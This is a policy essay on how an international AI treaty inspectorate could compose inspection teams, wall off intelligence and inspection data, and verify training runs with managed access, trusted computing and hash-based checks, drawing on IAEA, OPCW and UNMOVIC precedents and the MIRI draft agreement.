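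Having inspectors openly represent their governments has some advantages. After UNSCOM, neither frontier state would easily believe that the other's nationals had stopped reporting home. If they report openly, nobody has to pretend otherwise, and each side can prepare for what the other will try to learn. Each government also hears from its own people, which addresses the fear that a rival will cheat undetected. The arrangement serves other countries poorly, because there is no third inspector to notice if the two agree to overlook something, or to give an independent account if they disagree.

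### Putting a team together

Suppose that an AI inspectorate has 60 inspectors: 15 Americans, 15 Chinese and 30 from third countries. Of those 30, 16 come from US allies, 6 from states close to China and 8 from states in neither camp. Only 20 of the 60 are specialists who can tell from logs and network traffic whether chips are training a model. Because expertise is concentrated where the companies are, 9 of the specialists are American, 7 are Chinese, 3 come from US allies and 1 comes from a state in neither camp. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. Suppose also that each team has six members, including at least two specialists so that one can check the other's work.

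Suppose China requests an inspection of a data centre in Texas, and the United States requests one in Inner Mongolia. No inspector visits a site in their own country, and each of these frontier states refuses inspectors from the other's camp whenever the rules allow it.

| Rule | Inspectors left for the Texas site | Inspectors left for the Inner Mongolia site |
|---|---|---|
| Only American and Chinese inspectors, with no refusals | 15, of whom 7 are specialists | 15, of whom 9 are specialists |
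| Only third-country inspectors, and the host may refuse | 24, of whom 4 are specialists | 14, of whom 1 is a specialist |
| Only third-country inspectors, and both host and requester must approve | 8, of whom 1 is a specialist | 8, of whom 1 is a specialist |

Without third-country inspectors, six Chinese inspectors would go to Texas and six Americans to Inner Mongolia. Both teams would be very good at spotting a hidden training run, but equally good at learning how the company they were inspecting trains its models. Any finding would look like an accusation by a rival. A team of three inspectors from each country would not help much, because it could easily split three to three along national lines.

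If inspectors must come from third countries and only the host may refuse them, the sites in Texas and Inner Mongolia would be inspected very unequally. The Texas team would be competent because the United States has many allies with skilled inspectors, but China would certainly point out that most of the available inspectors come from those allies. For Inner Mongolia, China could reject inspectors from the same countries, which would leave too few specialists to form a team. The United States would conclude that only American sites are inspected properly.

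If both sides must approve each inspector, as in the MIRI draft agreement, the inequality disappears. The same eight people are then acceptable for both sites, but only one of them is a specialist and the rule requires two, so neither inspection can go ahead.

A mixed team could avoid this problem. It would consist of four of the eight third-country inspectors, including their one specialist, plus one American and one Chinese specialist. The same six people could inspect either site. Each frontier state would have to accept only one inspector from its rival, whom it could pick from a list of several, and that person would never work alone. A third-country inspector would lead the team and write the report, and the rival's specialist would be a witness if anyone later tried to soften it. Some secrets would probably still leak, but one rival inspector is easier to supervise than six.

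The arrangement is weakest where it relies on a single specialist from a state in neither camp. The MIRI draft agreement allows up to 20 short-notice inspections per country each year, so there could be 40 in the United States and China alone, more than one person could attend. A government that wanted to influence every result would also know whom to approach. The inspectorate would have to train more specialists from countries that both frontier states accept, preferably before its first inspection.

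## Information firewalls between the body and its member governments

Even a carefully balanced inspection team returns with photographs, logs and notes. An information firewall is the set of rules and technical barriers that limit who may see that material, inside an international body and outside it. It must also let governments give the body secret tips without exposing how they got them, while keeping what inspectors learn from governments, including the ones that sent the tips.

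Governments that expect their tips to leak will stop sending them, and a small inspectorate will then have little idea where to look. If inspection data leaks, inspections also become an easy way to spy on competitors. The United States and China probably know a good deal about each other's data centres already, but countries with weaker intelligence services would give away more information through leaks and get less in return.

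### Following a tip through the firewall

Suppose the United States intercepts messages suggesting that engineers at a data centre in Inner Mongolia are secretly training a large model. If inspectors asked about the messages, China would learn that somebody was reading them. The United States therefore gives the inspectorate the data centre's address and a reason for suspicion, but not the messages.

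A tip from an American intelligence service goes to one small office that handles all intelligence from governments. Its officials check whether the tip is plausible and whether it concerns something the treaty forbids, then pass it to the people who will plan the inspection. They may ask the American service to clarify the tip, but they never share the inspectors' findings or any other intelligence with any government.

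The office also gives the tip a classification level, which determines how staff must store, copy and send it. An AI inspectorate would want several levels, because its files would range from the number of inspections last year to the design of an unreleased model. If officials give nearly everything the highest level, staff will find it hard to work and will start ignoring the rules.

A need-to-know rule limits employees to the files their work requires, even if their clearance level covers more. On an inspection team, the network specialist sees the site's wiring plans but never learns who sent the tip, and the colleague who books the flights knows only the dates. Access logs record who opens, prints or copies each file. If someone reviews the logs, an analyst who works on Brazil but opens forty files on Chinese cooling systems can expect to be questioned about it that week.

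Originator control means whoever supplied information decides who else may have it. The inspectorate therefore needed American consent to show the American tip to France, and Chinese consent to show China's wiring plans to the United States.

This rule causes a serious problem when the body has to justify an accusation. From 2005 the IAEA held documents from the United States and other governments that appeared to describe Iranian research on nuclear weapons. The agency asked Iran to explain them, but reported in May 2008 that it was not permitted to give Iran copies of much of the material. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained, with some reason, that it could not answer evidence it was not allowed to examine.

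These firewalls depend on employees keeping secrets. Employees sign secrecy agreements and can lose their jobs or face prosecution if they break them. Prosecution is the weaker threat because international officials have immunity for their official acts, which the director-general has to waive before a national court can take the case. Prosecutors are also unlikely to be eager to charge an employee who leaked to the prosecutors' own government.

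### What the IAEA may tell its members

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, sets out the agency's main duty of confidentiality towards the states it inspects. The agency must take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and other confidential information. It may not publish what it learns through safeguards or pass it to any state, organization or person, except the Board of Governors and staff who need the information for safeguards work, and then only as far as the agency's job requires. The agency may also publish summaries about nuclear material if the board decides to and the states concerned agree.

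The exception for the board is large because the board consists of 35 governments. The director-general's 4 June report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), illustrates how much they receive. It lists Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities by city and estimates its enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. It also mentions regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 60%. The board lifted the restrictions on the report six days later.

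The board needs some of this detail, since it cannot judge whether uranium is missing without knowing how much there was. But this lets a government learn a lot about another country's nuclear programme without a leak. Israel, for example, belongs to the IAEA although it has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it can read what the agency circulates to its members.

An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty with every report. A bare statement that a company's declaration was false would convince few governments, but the evidence for it might include how many chips the company has, how it connects them and how long its training runs take. Paragraph 5 leaves the agency to decide how much disclosure is necessary, which gives a lot of discretion to a secretariat that some members already distrust.

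The stricter Additional Protocol requires the board to approve a more detailed system, which includes rules for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches. But the IAEA runs the breach procedures itself, so a state that suspects the agency of leaking has to ask it to investigate.

### What the OPCW adds

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers the subject at more length in an annex on confidentiality. The chemical industry had patents and processes to protect, much as AI companies do now. The annex requires the OPCW to request only the information it needs. The organization classifies confidential material as restricted, protected or highly protected, and shares it internally only with staff who need it.

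Each employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after the job ends. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about it. This notice gives the state a say over analysts at headquarters, as it already has over inspectors, and the analysts may see more than any inspector does.

The OPCW routinely sends its members one another's declarations, because the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention thought states needed them to be sure that others were complying. Members have to protect what they receive, but a leak can come from any of nearly two hundred governments as well as from the secretariat, which makes it much harder to trace.

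When there is sufficient sign of a breach, the director-general must investigate, and can discipline the employee and, in serious cases, waive immunity. Disputes between a member state and the organization go to a separate commission. The conference of all member states appoints its 20 members, four from each of the five regional groups. This improves on the IAEA's arrangement because the accused organization does not judge its own case. The commission has decided no publicly known case, so nobody can say how well it would work under pressure.

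Under the annex, the organization is also not liable for breaches by its staff. If an employee leaked a company's secret process, the OPCW could dismiss the employee without compensating the company. A leaked training method might be worth billions of dollars to an AI developer, and dismissing the inspector responsible would do little to make up for the loss.

The director-general's power to investigate was tested in 2019, when an internal engineering assessment of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public. Its findings conflicted with the OPCW's official report. The director-general ordered an investigation, and in February 2020 the investigators concluded that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality. The procedure could evidently identify people, but the document had revealed a disagreement among the staff, and critics of the official report saw the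 two men as whistleblowers whom the organization was punishing.

A firewall can therefore protect a captured secretariat from being exposed by its own employees. One remedy would be to let inspectors take objections to a commission like the OPCW's, whose members could read the secret evidence. An inspector who thought somebody had softened a report would then have an option besides staying silent or going to the press.

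### One-way intelligence at UNMOVIC

UNMOVIC's rules were a response to the American use of UNSCOM for spying. Amorim's panel, whose members included UNSCOM's deputy chairman Charles Duelfer, recommended that the relationship with intelligence providers be "one-way only". It gave as much attention to the governments supplying the intelligence, calling for clear procedures for receiving, storing and opening sensitive information. It expected governments to share more if they trusted the body's security.

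The United Nations plan of April 2000 for UNMOVIC created an Office for Outside Information. Only this office and Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, could accept intelligence from governments. The official in charge would assess each item critically and share sensitive ones only with Blix and the people he named. Need-to-know rules also covered the central database and could cover the sites and timing of inspections. Another unit would interpret aerial and satellite images, which UNMOVIC's predecessor, UNSCOM, had needed government analysts to do.

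The channel could not be perfectly one-way. Under the plan, UNMOVIC could ask providers for clarification and tell them what kinds of information it wanted, and these requests would reveal something about its interests. If an AI inspectorate asked the American government for old satellite pictures of the north cooling tower at one Chinese data centre, the Americans would learn where the inspectors were looking and could guess why. The office could hide its interest by asking about ten sites at once, but it would have to do this for every request.

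UNMOVIC owed intelligence services nothing in return for their tips, so it was free to say when those tips were bad. Blix said in 2003 that his inspectors had found something at only three of the sites the services had suggested, and no banned weapons at any of them. By then the United States and its allies had already invaded Iraq, so his independent judgement had not prevented the invasion.

The plan did not create a body where Iraq could report a suspected leak. Amorim's panel had suggested that a group of commissioners might hear Iraqi complaints about inspections, but the plan describes the commissioners mainly as Blix's advisers.

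### Iran's allegations against the IAEA

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Both countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iranian officials accuse the IAEA of several failures of confidentiality, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The gravest accusation is that the agency secretly helped the attackers. Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025) reports that Iran accused the agency of sharing details of Iranian nuclear research facilities with the United States and Israel. In November 2026, Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's atomic energy organization, told the Russian broadcaster RT that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, had in effect become an enemy, "relaying information on to them". Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses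 IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports that the agency did not immediately respond.

Grossi's public replies have dealt mainly with a related charge, that his report on Iran shortly before the first attack gave Israel a pretext. According to The National (2025), he told Al Jazeera that it was "absolutely absurd" to call an IAEA report a green light for an attack. He also told the American programme Frontline that nobody informs him of military operations in advance, according to Israel National News. Neither answer rules out a leak by a member of his staff, and his word alone could hardly do so for an agency with some 2,500 employees.

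The public evidence for a secret leak is thin. Iranian sources gave documents to the outlet Iran View 24 as proof that Grossi had colluded with Israel, but The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, reported that at least some of them were public records of his visits. Esmaeil Khatib, then Iran's intelligence minister, said his service had obtained Israeli files containing photographs and personal details of Grossi and his family. He took this as a sign that Israel had spied on the agency, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. If Khatib was right, information may have been stolen from the agency, which is a different failure from handing it over.

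A new enrichment plant at Isfahan offers a partial test of whether the attackers relied on information from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iran told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. They never got there, and a year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. Iran says the plant also came under attack. If the attackers were aiming at it, they probably found it without the agency's help. But Iran has not confirmed the plant's condition, and bombs meant for something else at Isfahan may have hit it.

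The attackers also struck missile launch sites and Revolutionary Guard command posts, which the IAEA does not inspect, so they clearly had good sources of their own. Darya Dolzikova notes in RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* that Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for the June 2025 strikes. This doesn't rule out a leak, because an attacker who already knows where a building is could still use an inspector's floor plan to decide where to aim.

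Another Iranian complaint, about early leaks, is easier to confirm. On 13 November 2026 the Associated Press described a confidential IAEA report on the same day that the agency sent it to member states (carried by Naharnet as *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Two days later, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, complained of repeated early leaks to Western media, blamed American and European pressure, and called the leaks an intentional flaw in the agency's management. Early disclosure does happen, but it is much less clear that the agency's managers intend it, since any government that receives a report can give it to a journalist.

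Iran's mission in Vienna also objected to Grossi's public remarks about the location of nuclear materials and facilities, calling them an unauthorized disclosure that violated the safeguards agreement, according to IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi's Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*. Whether they did depends on how much the board and the public needed to know, which paragraph 5 does not settle. A director-general who names a storage site may be warning the world about unmonitored uranium, but he also reveals its location.

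The IAEA has also accused Iran, saying in a confidential report of 31 May 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly sensitive agency documents, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). Grossi said this had happened a few years earlier. If so, Iran could have learned what the inspectors knew and what they would ask next. Outsiders cannot verify the accusation because the IAEA has not published its evidence, and they cannot verify Iran's claim about the leak either.

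States also try to steal information from inspectorates, and rules against sharing information with governments don't prevent this. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked next door.

### What happened to access

By the end of June 2025, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to Iran International's *Iran accuses IAEA chief of enabling strikes on nuclear sites* (2025), foreign minister Abbas Araghchi had said that parliament's vote for suspension was a direct result of IAEA chief Rafael Grossi's actions. Araghchi was accusing Grossi of helping a political resolution through the agency's board, not of leaking secrets.

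In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. By 19 November, Grossi told the board, inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the strikes had missed (IAEA, 2025). The next day the board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. After the attacks of February 2026, inspectors entered only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. By November 2026, the agency had been unable for well over a year to check 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

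In its letters to the agency, Iran has mostly blamed the attacks and the threat of more. It wrote in February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In August Eslami ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until there was an approved wartime protocol, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Iran raised confidentiality again in November, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and told the agency that nobody must disclose, misuse or exploit such information. On 30 November it was still refusing the agency's demands, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

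The allegations of leaking were probably a minor cause of Iran's refusal to admit inspectors. Iran had already stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the bombardment would have been reason enough to keep inspectors out. But suspicion of the agency made the refusal easier to defend at home, and the agency had no quick way to dispel that suspicion.

Dolzikova warns that the strikes could persuade other governments that openness to inspectors helps an enemy find targets. The location of a large data centre is seldom secret, because the site uses a lot of land and electricity. But inspectors would also learn which transformer or cooling plant an attacker could hit to shut down the whole site. A state that expected a rival to attack its data centres would want to protect those details at least as carefully as its models.

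### The MIRI draft agreement removes the firewall

The MIRI draft agreement takes the opposite approach to UNMOVIC's by requiring its technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want each government to be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction, because neither would trust a secretariat to decide what it needs to know.

Giving both frontier states the inspectors' raw data has advantages. A director-general under pressure from one state could not suppress evidence, because the other would already have it. Neither government could withhold what the inspectors had recorded, as the United States did when it decoded UNSCOM's recordings and chose what to share. The two governments could also debate what the data meant without first disputing what it was. If the greatest danger is that a rival cheats for six months unnoticed,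 speed and completeness may well matter more than secrecy.

The rule makes it hard to protect sources, however. If the United States told the technical body about the intercepted messages from Inner Mongolia, and the body had to pass on everything, China would receive the tip as well. Taken literally, the rule would also require the body to share the names of whistleblowers, and the draft relies on them to find hidden chips and banned research. Each frontier state would probably keep its best intelligence to itself and use the technical body only for what it was willing to show the other. An exception for tips and informants would solve much of this, but it would give somebody the power to decide what counts as a tip.

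Third states would lose the most. The draft would locate the world's AI chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and intelligence agencies' work. Suppose the United Arab Emirates declares a data centre and admits inspectors. Washington and Beijing would both learn how many chips the centre has, what they are running and whatever the inspectors noticed about the building. The Emirates would have no matching right to see what the inspectors found in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

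The two governments that received this information would also lead enforcement, which under the draft includes sanctions and, if needed, the disruption of dangerous AI projects. Their countries would also be home to the Emirates' strongest competitors. After what happened to Iran, a government would have good reason to worry that a list of monitored sites could be used to choose targets.

As a compromise, the two frontier states could receive raw data only about each other's sites. For data centres elsewhere, the technical body would report whether it had found a violation and release the evidence only if it had. The frontier states also fear cheating by third countries, so they might object to this limit. But they could rely on mixed inspection teams that included an inspector from each of them, and the case for also sending them raw data, such as the wiring plans of data centres in the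 Emirates, would be fairly weak.

### What an audit could prove

People outside a firewall can rarely tell whether it works. A leak may leave no trace, and a government that acts on leaked information can nearly always say it had another source. Governments that lawfully receive the body's reports could also be the source of a leak, which adds dozens of suspects. To show that it was not the source, the body might have to publish the information it was accused of leaking.

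Access logs are most useful for narrowing down the possible sources of a leak. Suppose an AI company finds its unusual network design in a rival's new data centre and blames the inspectorate. If the logs show that nobody opened the design file before the rival started building, the leak probably came from somewhere else. If they show that four people did, investigators know whom to interview. But the logs can't record what an inspector saw on site and remembered, and a skilled hacker may have altered them.

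The body can trace a published document to the government that received it by giving each government a copy with slightly different wording or spacing. This would help with the early leaks that Baghaei complained about, as long as the journalist published the text or showed it to somebody. It would not help with a floor plan that a foreign air force studied in private. In that case, the body could plant a false detail in a few files and see whether anyone acted on it, but deliberately putting errors in inspection records is dangerous for an organization that depends on their accuracy.

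Someone independent also has to examine the access logs. A state that complains of a breach will want to know which foreign nationals opened its files, but the body can't give it the logs because they would reveal which sites its analysts find suspicious. A standing commission like the OPCW's could read them on the state's behalf if it also had technical staff and the right to question employees. It would publish whether it had found a breach within a fixed period, such as 90 days, without disclosing the secret information.

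Such a commission might have helped the IAEA in 2025. Iran could have taken its evidence there, and failing to bring any would have weakened its accusation. Grossi could have cited the commission's findings rather than relying on his own denial. Iran might have rejected an unwelcome result, but other countries would have had more information for deciding whom to believe.

Routine checks would matter more than these rare disputes. Auditors from countries that both frontier states accept could test a random sample of files each year, try to break into the network, and publish how many improper accesses they found and what happened to the people responsible. A body that reported a few violations every year would be more believable than one that reported none. But even the best audit comes after a secret has leaked, so a company with billions of dollars at stake will care more about how much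 information inspectors can collect in the first place.

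## Protecting company and state secrets during an inspection

An international AI body can best protect secrets by checking a company's declaration while learning as little else as possible, because it cannot leak information its inspectors never collected. Methods range from covering equipment with a sheet to running a calculation that outputs only a yes or a no. Each method also gives the inspected company or state some control over what inspectors learn, and it could misuse that control.

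### What an inspection could expose

A company's most valuable secret is usually a model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards by retraining it. The table ranks the main kinds of information by the harm a leak would typically do. The order is a judgement, and some governments would rank some items differently.

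| Rank | Information | Harm from a leak | Why inspectors might need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights | A rival gets a finished model at once | To test the model or repeat part of its training |
| 2 | Military and intelligence uses | An enemy learns about plans and weaknesses | To confirm that a secret site is not training a banned model |
| 3 | Training code and methods | Rivals train better models for less money | To check how much computing a run used |
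| 4 | Customer records | Strangers read patients' files or users' private questions | To confirm that chips were serving customers |
| 5 | Training data | A rival saves years of collecting, and private material gets out | To repeat part of the training |
| 6 | Chip numbers and layout | Competitors learn the company's capacity, and attackers learn what to hit | To account for every chip |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly distinguishes between how a company uses its chips and which chips it owns. Records of use contain model weights and methods, which directly benefit whoever obtains them. Records of ownership are less useful to a competitor. An adversary could use them to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. A government that expects an air strike would still rank the last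 row of the table much higher.

Large secrets are also easier to protect from inspectors than small ones. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. An inspector could carry that out on a pocket-sized drive but could not memorize it, so a search at the door works well. A trick for training models more cheaply may fit in one sentence, which an inspector could remember and no search would find.

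### Supervised reading

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow but monitor training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Before such a run, the state must disclose all the training code and data and estimate the total number of operations. Staff of the technical body read the material under supervision, either at the site or over a secure connection. A log records their access, safeguards prevent copying, and inspectors may not take away storage devices or data. If a state does not give the staff enough access, the body can refuse to allow the run.

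The next clause undoes much of this protection. On request, the state must give the technical body the finished model and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Inspectors leave without any data, but the body can still obtain the model, which is the most valuable item at the site. Because the body must share everything with the United States and China, both would receive it too. A Brazilian bank that trained a model on its customers' transactions would have to accept that two foreign governments could get a copy.

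The damage would be limited in some respects. Models in this range would take less computing to train than DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so few of them would be worth stealing for their general abilities. The draft also allows only training techniques from an approved list, so there would be fewer secret methods to discover. Even so, the body could monitor most of these runs without keeping the weights, by testing checkpoints at the site and taking away the scores.

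Inspectors of AI developers would want more than code. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists interviews, documents and detailed records of training runs.

Logging what inspectors read does not stop them from remembering it, so one way to protect a company's methods is to limit how long inspectors spend reading its code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests letting an inspector see the code only while the company runs its usual permitted work and instruments record the chips' power use and network traffic. The instruments keep running afterward, and the inspector returns to the code only if the readings stop matching the recorded pattern. This could happen often at a company that updates its software every week.

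### Managed access

Under managed access, inspectors enter a site but the host limits what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists what a host may do during a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Staff may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. The host may ask inspectors to pick buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases may admit only certain inspectors to a particular area. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists, so that a company's other ingredients stay secret.

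A host that uses these rights to close a room must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing banned is happening inside. Otherwise, a host could end an inspection by closing a room.

In a data centre, managed access works best for hardware. Inspectors could count chips, read serial numbers and trace cables while the screens were off. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections to locate chips could begin immediately if states allowed them. They also describe a limit on connections between chips that inspectors could check without reading any code. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering users' questions needs far less traffic between groups of chips. An operator could, for example, use fast connections within groups of 128 chips and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would then monitor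 the cables and switches in person and by camera. Advances in training methods could make this limit less useful, so the inspectorate would have to review it regularly.

Managed access is much less useful for software. A chemical plant can cover a reactor to hide its design, and inspectors can still detect a nerve agent by taking a sample. If the suspected violation is a computer program, the company's secret and the only evidence may be on the same screen.

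Military sites are the hardest case. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, even those that have nothing to do with AI. Their draft allows lighter access at military sites, which they concede could make the agreement look unfair. The two frontier states probably have the most military computing to exempt, which would add to other countries' fear that inspectors will be lenient with powerful states. To reduce the problem, Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors have less reason to go near them.

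### Rooms and computers that both sides trust

To check software thoroughly, inspectors need a computer that neither side can secretly control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a "trusted cluster" that the inspectorate and the host would both help secure. The inspectorate supplies, guards and operates the computers in an inner room, so it can rely on the results. The host controls the outer room, including every cable and everyone who leaves, so it can be confident that only the agreed results get out. Metal shielding blocks radio signals. The company can then load its weights, code and data without handing them to a foreign government.

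People working in such a room could design new tests as they learned more, which would make them better investigators but also expose them to more secrets. The inspectorate could limit how much they see between tests, or ask volunteers to live in isolation for a while. An AI system could also do the work, and staff could erase its memory afterwards. But a company would have to build that system, and the United States and China would be unlikely to trust an auditor built in the other country.

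### A calculation that returns only yes or no

An inspection reveals the least information when both sides agree on a question in advance and a machine reports only the answer. Arms control has simple versions of this. OPCW inspectors can set their chemical analyser to report only matches with a library of relevant substances. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure plutonium in a closed container and show inspectors a red or green light, but not the readings that could reveal a weapon's design. They built prototypes but never used them for real inspections.

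For AI, the equivalent is confidential computing, a feature of some chips that runs an approved program in a sealed-off area called a secure enclave. This is meant to stop even the computer's owner from reading what is inside. The chip then signs the result with a secret digital key to show which program produced it.

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model in Texas with 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, an amount the MIRI draft agreement permits with approval. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) sets out a procedure for checking one piece of a training run. With random selection added, it would work like this:

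1. During training, the company regularly saves the weights and the other values it would need to resume the run. For each saved file it computes a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint, and gives the hashes to the inspectorate. They don't reveal the weights, but changing even one weight would change the hash. The company has now committed itself to its records.
2. The inspectorate picks a segment of the run at random. The company did not know which one it would pick when it handed over the hashes.
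3. The company loads the saved files for that segment into the enclave, which computes the hashes again. If any of them differs from the recorded one, the result is FAIL.
4. The enclave repeats the calculations for some of the model's layers and compares the new output, ŷ, with the recorded output, y. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so the program allows a small error. The output passes if ‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ, where the bars measure the overall size of a list of numbers and τ is an agreed tolerance, such as 0.001.
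5. The enclave does the same for the corrections that training made to the weights, and checks the updated weights.
6. The chip signs the word PASS or FAIL, and the inspectorate receives only that.

Checking one segment would prove little, so the inspectorate would check many. If 5% of the segments were false and the inspectorate tested 60 at random, its chance of finding at least one false segment would be 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%.

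Even if every segment passes, the inspectorate knows only that the declared run happened as recorded, and it still has to find out what else the chips did. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company can account for 7 million, 200,000 remain. At 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, those hours could supply 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, too few for a banned run of 10<sup>24</sup>. Three such months could supply enough, so the inspectorate has to keep a running total.

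Checking a chatbot's answers in this way would require the company to keep its customers' questions, which some AI companies let clients forbid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping only a random sample, deleting records after a few days, or letting large customers store their own. Storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model.

Inspectors could not reconstruct a two-terabyte model from a thousand yes-or-no answers, because the answers contain at most a thousand bits of information and the model has 16 trillion. But a single answer can reveal a secret, such as whether a military model can plan a particular kind of cyberattack. The treaty therefore has to settle which questions inspectors may ask. If the inspected state can reject questions one by one, it controls what the inspectors can find.

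A FAIL result alone would also persuade fewer governments than a document would. The host would probably blame a faulty chip, and it might be right. The inspectorate could repeat the test on a second machine and, if the records failed again, insist on supervised reading of the relevant segment. That way, the company would have to reveal more only where its records had failed twice.

### What is ready

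Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each method would take to prepare.

| Method | What leaves the site | Estimated preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors read the code | Their notes and memories | 1–2 years |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Facts about chips and cables | 1–2 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Results the host has checked | 1–6 years |
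| Repeating parts of a training run | Yes or no | 1–5 years |
| Enclave check that the tested model is the one in use | Yes or no | 1–4 years |

The lower ends of these ranges have passed, and some of the software now exists. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-software nonprofit, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing either side's material. Microsoft offers a service that runs a language model in a protected environment and lets outsiders verify which versions of the model and its instructions have been approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that fixes the hashes of the model and of each party's private data before a calculation and then ties them to the answer, so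 each party can confirm that the calculation used exactly what it submitted.

Commercial use of confidential computing is patchy. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Nvidia documents it for its H100 and B200 chips, but that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer it through the interfaces customers use to reach their models. It also found no documentation of the technique from Anthropic, but *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* cites a technical approach that Anthropic published. These accounts are partly compatible, since a company may publish a design without selling a service based on it.

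A product that protects a bank's data from its cloud provider may not protect an AI model from a foreign government. Both *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and Scher and Thiergart doubt that the security features of existing chips would withstand a well-funded state. Remedies include simpler security hardware with published designs and long testing by outside experts. Little of this work was under way in early 2025, and the main grants for it totaled a few million dollars. AI agents may since have sped up the programming, but states would still have to manufacture the hardware and persuade their rivals to trust it.

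Some newer methods depend less on a single trusted chip. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) includes a way to settle a dispute between two computers that report different results for the same calculation, as long as at least one is honest. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. If each step halved the part in dispute, a model a thousand times larger would need about ten more steps. The method covers running a trained model but not training one.

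The United States and China could each supply one of the computers, and each would trust its own. As with inspectors, other countries would benefit from a third computer from outside both camps, in case the two governments agreed on the same false answer.

### Why drug companies resisted inspectors and chemical companies accepted them

Technical protections will matter little if an industry persuades its government to keep inspectors out. This is partly what happened with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required certain laboratories and factories to declare their work. Inspectors would have investigated suspected violations and made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, where the host would have decided how much they saw.

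The negotiations collapsed after the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other members in July 2001 that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. He argued that it would do little to catch violators and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

PhRMA, the trade association of American drug companies, had long opposed random visits. Its members feared that inspectors would learn how they made their products or obtain a valuable strain of microbe. They also worried that a visit would make the public associate them with germ warfare. They were more willing to accept investigations of specific, well-supported suspicions.

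Industry was only one cause of the failure. The US government also wanted to protect its own research on defences against germ weapons, and some independent experts agreed that the inspections were too weak to find much. But the companies' case about secrets was weaker than it sounded, because Britain and several other countries had held practice visits at commercial sites and reported that managed access could protect confidential information.

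Chemical companies had similar worries but decided to help write the rules. The American manufacturers' association advised negotiators during the 1980s, and companies opened plants for trial inspections while governments could still change the text. In 1997 the association urged the US Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. It had a commercial reason. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, and the association estimated that American firms could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join.

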